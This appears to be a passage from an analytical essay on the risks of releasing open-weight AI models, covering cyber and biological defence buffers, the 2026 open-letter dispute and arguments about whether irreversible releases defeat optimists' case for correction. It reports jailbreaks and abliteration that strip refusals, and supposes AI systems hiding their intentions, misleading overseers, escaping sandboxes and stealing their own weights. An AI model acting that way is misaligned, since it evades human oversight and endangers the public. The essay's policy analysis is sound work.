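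Defenders used the buffer that began in April. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. This gave them a head start, but someone still has to write a fix for each flaw, and everyone who uses the software has to install that fix.

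Publishing a repair can also show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. Kumari reports that the model combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. When anyone can do this, an organisation that takes two months to install repairs will be exposed for most of that time. Even if it used the original buffer well, it has to become permanently faster at installing them.

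Biological defences take longer. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests and refuse sequences that could help someone build a dangerous virus. OpenAI recommended better screening in its 2024 comment to the NTIA, and Toner recommended it a year later. Both cited a 2023 executive order that called for it, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as *Beyond the Binary* recounts. It's hard to see how a government could write a new screening rule, get suppliers at home and abroad to follow it, and check that they do within a four-month buffer.

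The buffer may be longer in biology than in computer security, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. But for some biological abilities the buffer may have already ended. When Meta tested Muse Spark in April 2026, one open-weight model did slightly better than Muse Spark on biological tasks. Governments would do better to start work on DNA screening and vaccines now than to wait for clear warning signs in a hosted model.

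### Warning defenders before release

In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI also suggested that if rigorous tests show that a model poses severe risks to public safety or national security, the developer could notify infrastructure providers, or limit access through an API, before making the model widely available. This would give defenders time and a reason to prepare. OpenAI modelled the idea on responsible disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw keeps it secret for a while so that defenders can repair their systems.

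The comparison with responsible disclosure is useful, but it makes model releases look better than they are. A software company that learns of a flaw usually knows what to repair, while a water company that hears of a powerful new hacking model knows only that some of its systems may be in danger. Responsible disclosure also usually leaves users with a repaired program. When the embargo on an open-weight model ends, the developer releases a model that is just as dangerous as before, so safety depends on what everyone else did in the meantime.

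Disclosing a flaw in the model itself achieves even less. The security company Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, and got it to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News reported the case. Even if Moonshot had replied promptly, it could not have repaired the copies that people had already downloaded.

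Z.AI came close to OpenAI's proposal when it gave selected partners early access to GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14 and said the public release would follow in about two weeks. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying the release of weights.

Two weeks is enough for a partner to test its own products and perhaps repair the worst flaws, but a hospital that has to replace equipment needs far longer. Anthropic's April announcement of what Mythos Preview could do was a more useful warning for the hospital. People everywhere can learn about a new ability from an early hosted model, and a delay before the first comparable open-weight release gives them a little more time to prepare.

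Z.AI also said that only verified users would get the model's most sensitive security functions. That restriction holds only where Z.AI runs the model.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the performance of the best American models at a much lower cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation.

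Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, responded on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

The letter concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. Open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses, while closed ones can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

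Hugging Face, for example, had just used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents after closed models refused to help. AISI measured GLM-5.2 as four to seven months behind the frontier, but it was good enough for the work. The investigators apparently needed a model that would answer their requests more than they needed the most capable one.

Hosted models could have met the same need if their providers had switched off the relevant filters for a trusted defender, as programmes like Glasswing are meant to allow. But a company that discovers a break-in may not have time to apply for special access. With open weights, it can start immediately without asking permission and keep sensitive evidence on its own machines. This case is strong evidence that open models can help defenders, but one case isn't enough to tell whether they help attackers more.

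Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 in a post on the company's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed that openness strengthens competition and gives customers more control.

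Amodei disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take several years at best. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines.

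The two sides are partly thinking of different threats. In software, a defender who finds a flaw can send one repair to millions of machines, so a model that finds flaws can greatly help defenders if people install repairs promptly. In biology, finding a weakness in the human body doesn't produce a vaccine, and every person has to be protected separately. The letter's argument is much stronger for software, which is also where its evidence comes from.

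Its call for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" is harder to accept for open weights. If a published model has to cause harm before anyone restricts it, the restriction can apply only to later models. Amodei would instead use tests before release and exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

### The report on GLM-5.3

On September 29 Anthropic published findings by Fasano and colleagues, who argue that models comparable to Mythos Preview are now publicly available. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. The researchers concluded that these weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledged that the models' abilities can also help defenders.

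Better safeguards would have made less difference than this comparison suggests. Anthropic's researchers also modified the weights by abliteration, which suppresses a model's tendency to refuse. Kumari reports that the altered model still performed most of its normal tasks. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Safeguards that blocked every simple attack would still not have stopped people who looked for an abliterated version.

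In *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Ahmed (2026) was sceptical of the report, finding the result unsurprising and pointing to the computing power the model requires and to Anthropic's commercial interest. The hardware is a real obstacle to running the full model privately. But the Chrome exploit came from the smaller version and cost about $20 through Z.AI's API, so an attacker willing to risk being noticed by a provider does not need that hardware.

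Anthropic also has a commercial interest. During the July dispute, The Next Web pointed out that the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, which gave Anthropic a direct commercial grievance, but added that this doesn't make the safety case wrong. CAISI, which sells no models, had published its own assessment twelve days before Anthropic's report and rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That supports Anthropic on the model's abilities, though not necessarily on how much harm will follow.

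OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on August 17, before either assessment, that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article says the fear might be exaggerated, because British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 could not run code of its choosing, the most severe outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 with their safeguards off. GLM-5.3's 50 complete exploits on the same benchmark make the Kimi result much less reassuring. The closed models' score is more encouraging because it suggests that defenders who can use those models without safeguards still have stronger tools than the public does.

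### Government tests

In July, Amodei believed there was nearly a consensus for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. Early the next month, the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters story that The Straits Times ran as *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

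CAISI still published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, so the government has not stopped studying open-weight models. The decision probably concerns tests that developers agree to before release, which leaves CAISI free to examine any model that the public can download. The assessment is therefore not evidence that the administration has changed its mind.

The timing of a test determines what people can do with the result. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, about three weeks after its weights came out, so the result could only inform defenders. Governments had a better opportunity with Kimi K3, because Moonshot offered it as a hosted model from July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined the model before the planned weight release and found it significantly below the latest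 frontier models. If the result had been alarming, Moonshot could still have kept the weights private, and defenders could have used the delay to prepare.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* expresses little concern about governments' reluctance to act early. People hate paying to prepare for a disaster but react strongly after the first one, so the essay predicts that a costly wave of hacking would quickly lead to a ban. It expresses less concern about bioterrorism than many do because most attempts fail, and the median death toll of the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI would presumably make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, which would give governments a smaller attack to react to. The essay acknowledges the strongest objection, that attempts are so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no attempt between those two points.

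Even a quick ban on open-weight releases would cover only later models. Hospitals and DNA suppliers would need defences against the model used in the first attack for as long as it remained useful to attackers, and the time to build those defences before an attack would already have passed.

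## Whether irreversible release defeats the argument that developers get many tries

Optimists such as Paul Christiano and Clara Collier answer the single-shot premise by pointing out that developers learn from many weaker systems before the stakes become extreme. Open-weight models invite an objection to this answer:

1. Optimists expect AI to go well because developers can correct the systems they deploy.
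2. Correcting a deployed system requires control over it.
3. Publishing a model's weights ends that control.
4. Therefore, the optimists' argument does not cover open-weight models.

The reasoning is valid, so an optimist who wants to escape the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

### What optimists expect developers to correct

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) argues that hardly anyone gets a complex system exactly right on the first try, so safety depends on a feedback loop in which people evaluate how an AI behaves, choose a corrective action and intervene. If progress is slow, each new system will be only modestly more powerful than the last, and developers can use well-tested AIs from one generation to help align the next.

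A developer can learn from a released model without recalling it, as Meta did when it used complaints about Llama 2 to make Llama 3 refuse fewer harmless requests. Publishing the weights may even help. Belrose calls neural networks white boxes because researchers can read and change everything inside them, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same access. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* similarly argued that the group's plan to publish a model like GPT-3 would do more good than harm by enabling more safety research on such models.

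Intervening is harder once a model's weights are public, because the copies are out of the developer's reach. This is true however slowly AI improves, whereas Belrose thinks the main reason to fear having only one shot is a fast takeoff, in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable. Belrose also quotes Sam Altman, who wanted to learn early while "limiting the number of one-shot-to-get-it-right scenarios that we have". Each open-weight release adds such a scenario, usually a small one, because the developer gets only one chance with the version it publishes.

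So the premise is half right, because optimists do rely on correction but much of it takes place in the next model.

Belrose was writing about a pause in AI research, not open weights, but her definitions show how far her optimism extends to them. She distinguishes alignment (an AI tries to do what its operator wants) from robustness (people cannot manipulate it into misbehaving). An open-weight model that helps a criminal write malware could count as aligned, since it is doing what the person running it wants.

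Belrose later wrote an essay, *AI is easy to control*, with Quintin Pope, another AI researcher. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by a much more pessimistic critic. A comment on that reply quotes them as rejecting the idea that jailbreaks show AI to be hard to control, since they see a jailbreak as a way for a user to control the model. That may answer people who fear that AI will disobey everyone, but it doesn't address what an obedient model could do for a terrorist. A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* thought that AI might naturally turn out aligned enough not to exterminate us, but that preventing all misuse by bad actors was "nigh impossible".

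Pope has a different reason to favour openness. In the same 2023 debate about a pause, he argued that AI tends to concentrate power, and he opposed regulation that would leave it with a few supposedly safer companies. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) likewise warns of a "digital feudalism" in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they use. Someone who accepts that open weights can't be recalled could still support publishing them for this reason. But even if this reason makes openness worth the risk, it doesn't show that developers can correct their mistakes.

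### Correction by people other than the developer

Some corrections work without control over the model. Many computer programs are written in C, an old language in which small mistakes in handling memory can let attackers in. Bengio and colleagues describe TRACTOR, a project funded by the American defence research agency DARPA to translate such programs into Rust, a language that prevents most of these mistakes. If the project succeeds, attackers will no longer be able to exploit most memory flaws in the translated programs, whichever model they use.

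But nobody is responsible for society's defences as a whole, whereas a developer that fixes its own model knows who is responsible for the work and can see when it is finished. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers bear only some of the consequences of the risks they create, which gives them limited reason to pay for protection. The UK's AI Security Institute has offered grants of up to £4 million in total for safeguarding societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, but the companies behind a single data-centre project, Stargate, have pledged $500 billion over four years. There is also little evidence yet on which defences work.

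Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over that model but gives control to its users. A hospital that finds its open-weight model misreading dosages can retrain it or add a filter that afternoon. With a hosted model, it might have to wait for the company to agree that there is a problem. Open weights work best when the person harmed by a fault also runs the model, because a user such as a fraudster has no wish to correct the harm a model does to other people.

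Commercial hosts keep some control over the copies they run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes money and expertise, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. That should keep out many casual criminals, but well-resourced groups are also the best able to avoid commercial hosts. Even a model as large as Muse Spark Open can already run without one.

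### Irreversible releases and irreversible catastrophes

The objection conflates losing control of a model with losing the chance to try again. A release is irreversible if nobody can end the use of the weights, but developers can still try again unless it causes a catastrophe that people can't recover from well enough to apply its lessons. OpenAI's publication of GPT-2 in 2019 was irreversible, but the world recovered from whatever harm it did, and OpenAI went on to build better models.

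| | People can recover from the harm | People cannot recover from the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | A chatbot flatters its users until the company restores an older version | A model takes control before anyone switches it off |
| Open-weight model | A flattering chatbot stays in use until people replace it | A model helps someone start a devastating pandemic |

The optimists' argument needs failures to be recoverable, and open-weight failures often are. However, they tend to cost more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people download gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two 2025 open-weight models, more than three million times a month from Hugging Face. Suppose that a fault in a popular model like this does 100 units of harm in the first month, and that each month 10% of the remaining users switch to a corrected model. The total harm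 is

100 + 90 + 81 + … = 100 / 0.1 = 1,000.

If the company had hosted the model and withdrawn it after a week, the harm would have been about 25. Publishing the weights made the harm 40 times as large, but the developer can still learn from the mistake and release something better. The real total could be higher, because some users may never switch. Faults also spread to products built on the model, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, these complex supply chains make it harder to find a good point to intervene.

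Most misuse by individuals is recoverable in the same sense. Banks survive fraud and learn from it, although open weights can slow that learning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that developers cannot trace a particular case of misuse to its source. They also can't ensure that the model's images or text stay labelled as AI-generated, because users can remove the labels. After a wave of scams with faked voices, investigators might know that criminals had used AI but not which model, so its developer would not know what to change in the next one.

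An attack with a virus that spreads around the world is different, because millions might die before anyone applied the lesson. The optimists' argument doesn't cover open-weight models that could make such an attack substantially easier, even if AI improves gradually and the models do exactly what their users want.

### When everyone gets a try

People can also recover from some failures in which a model acts against human control. If an open-weight agent ignores its instructions and copies itself onto a few rented servers, people may be able to find and delete the copies, and researchers can study why the agent did it. Belrose's argument applies well here, because a system only modestly stronger than earlier ones will probably lose a struggle with everybody else.

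It works much less well for a system that could win. Suppose that such a model is on a company's servers, and that there is a 0.1% chance of it escaping human control. If the company publishes the weights and 1,000 groups run their own modified versions, each with the same independent chance of failure, the probability that none of them fails is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

If 1,000 groups run the released weights and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The risks are probably not independent, since groups that run the same weights will often see the same behaviour. But the groups will also differ, because some will remove the safeguards, some will attach powerful tools, and some will deliberately give the model dangerous goals. Optimists like many tries because developers can learn from each one, but when a single failure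 is fatal, each additional try raises the total risk.

*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a pessimistic response to Pope and Belrose, makes the argument about AI in general. Developers can test their theories in simulations, it argues, but if a theory fails against a system with real ways to subvert humanity, people die "rather than being able to thumbs-down, retrain, and try again". Hosting such a system doesn't remove this danger, because the system might prevent its developers from switching it off. Publishing its weights means thousands of people have to avoid the mistake instead of one company.

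How dangerous a published model is also depends on what other AI systems exist. In *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Sam Marks calls a permanent ban on open-sourcing powerful systems a bit naive. He imagines people colonising Mars in 2100 with the help of an aligned superintelligence. Publishing the weights of an old GPT model probably wouldn't matter then, because the superintelligence could defend people against anything the old model could do. On this view, weights too dangerous to publish today may become safe to publish later, when defenders have stronger systems.

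### Alexander's argument from the hosted lead

The essayist Scott Alexander applies a similar idea to the near future in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He accepts that nobody can permanently align an open-weight model against misuse or loss of control, because anyone can retrain it. But he thinks the best hosted models will stay about six months ahead. If they are aligned, they will have those six months to warn people about dangerous open models, prepare defences and work out a strategy. He expects the balance between attack and defence after that to favour humans and their aligned AIs, so he sees a limited threat of takeover from open weights.

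Alexander thinks campaigners should demand action in advance only if waiting for a first, smaller disaster would leave it too late. With hacking, he thinks governments can react after the first serious damage. He thinks waiting would be too late for takeover by a superintelligence, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike, and preparing could take years of alignment research. He also notes that holders of an open-weight model can use it but can't improve on it as a leading laboratory can. In 2016, when OpenAI planned to be open, he had feared that anyone with a model could become their own leading laboratory.

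Users cannot usually train a stronger successor, but they can make a model more dangerous by giving it better tools and training it further. If models become able to do AI research themselves, users will be better able to improve them.

#### A shorter lead

AISI has measured closed models' lead over open ones at about four months in computer security, and Zhang also says the gap has narrowed considerably. But how well aligned models can defend people depends partly on the length of that lead and partly on how much AI improves during it.

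Suppose some useful measure of ability doubles every six months. A hosted model with a four-month lead is then about 1.6 times as capable as the best open one. If ability instead doubles every two months, the same lead makes it four times as capable. Defenders would be better off wherever AI can do most of the work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. But a vaccine factory would take as long to build as before, and open models would reach each dangerous level sooner. So faster progress could strengthen Alexander's argument for software and weaken it for biology, even if the lead stayed the same.

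The argument would fail entirely for any danger that appeared first in an open-weight model. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* criticises well-known forecasts for attributing almost every major effect of AI to closed models run by one or two laboratories and governments. A developer of open weights can cause an unwelcome surprise just by training its model especially well for one dangerous task, even if it remains behind the leading companies in general.

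#### Attacks that are hard to stop

An escaped model running on scattered machines would have far less computing power than the companies' data centres, which supports Alexander's belief that defenders would have the advantage. Defenders could also lose early rounds, for example by having a few servers stolen, and still win. But this assumes that the model's way of attacking gives them several rounds.

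An AI attempting a takeover might instead use the same methods as a terrorist. Alexander expects a small biological attack to provoke a ban before a huge one is possible, partly because AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. A human group may well make a clumsy early attempt, but by Alexander's own reasoning, a superintelligent AI would wait until it could succeed. If an open-weight model could both design a virus and get people to make it, the small attack he is counting on might never come. He should therefore be no more confident about defending against an AI takeover than about defending against biological weapons.

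*Some thoughts on open-source AI* starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source, partly because of its value for alignment research, but raises the concern that attack will outpace defence. It suggests giving defenders time to build a new model into their defences before the developer publishes the weights. This builds on an idea from Marks but fixes the length of the delay, because bureaucracy and special interests could easily stall an open-ended process. As with OpenAI's similar proposal, a fixed period may be long enough for software but could end years before there is a vaccine.

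#### Hosted models that are not aligned

Alexander's argument depends on the hosted models being aligned, and he believes that nobody knows how to align AI yet. He also takes this as a reason to worry less about open weights, because if the big companies don't have their models under control, hobbyists aren't ruining a safe situation, and the stronger hosted models are the more urgent danger.

The comparison is reasonable, but it overlooks what happens if the companies discover the problem in time. Suppose they find in January that their best models cannot be trusted, and all stop running them. If their lead is four months and other developers continue, someone may publish the weights of a similarly capable model in May, perhaps with the same fault. Although the companies used their control well, they would have gained only four months, after which nobody could stop the new model. Belrose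 makes a similar point about national pauses, which she expects other countries' progress to cut short. Open weights would make the halt harder to extend, because governments could no longer do so by reaching an agreement with a few companies.

A misaligned hosted model is also a poor source of warnings. It might hide what open models can do, or recommend defences with gaps that it could later exploit. People would then have to rely on older, weaker models that they had better reason to trust. Those models might be no stronger than the open ones they were supposed to guard against, in which case the six-month lead would disappear even if open-weight developers had made no progress.

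### Theft of a hosted model's weights

A company can withdraw a hosted model only while nobody else has the weights. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) uses this weakness to support openness. It argues that if AI becomes powerful enough to threaten a catastrophe, restricting it to a few organisations could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. Other people could still get the models through blackmail, bribery or theft, and power would then go to those most willing to use those methods.

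Hosting a model doesn't guarantee that its release will stay reversible. Even if thieves had only a 5% chance each year of taking a company's weights, they would have about a 23% chance of succeeding within five years. After a theft, the company could still switch off its own copies, but it would have no more control over the stolen ones than Meta has over downloaded copies of Llama.

Theft and publication still have different consequences. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so a fraudster or a lone terrorist would probably never get it. Publishing the weights would certainly give the model to all of them, to avoid a theft that might not happen. But secrecy also hurts defenders, who cannot study the stolen copy and may not know they need to prepare. If the thief is a hostile state with the money to run the model on a large scale, the theft could be worse than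 an open release. The case for openness is therefore stronger for models that mainly help states than for those that mainly help individuals.

A stolen model may also be more dangerous than one its developer meant to publish. OpenAI, for example, kept hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss. A company that expects to keep a model on its servers may leave such material in for scientists and rely on account checks and filters to stop misuse, but neither would restrict someone who stole the weights.

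A model could even steal its own weights. The long-running system that OpenAI paused in 2026 had already found a way out of its sandbox. If a future system sent out its own weights in the same way, pausing the original would not stop the copy. The weights are at least hard to hide, because a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and a company can limit how much data leaves its servers. The company can also test a hosted model as if it were about to publish the weights, to learn beforehand how much damage a stolen copy could do.
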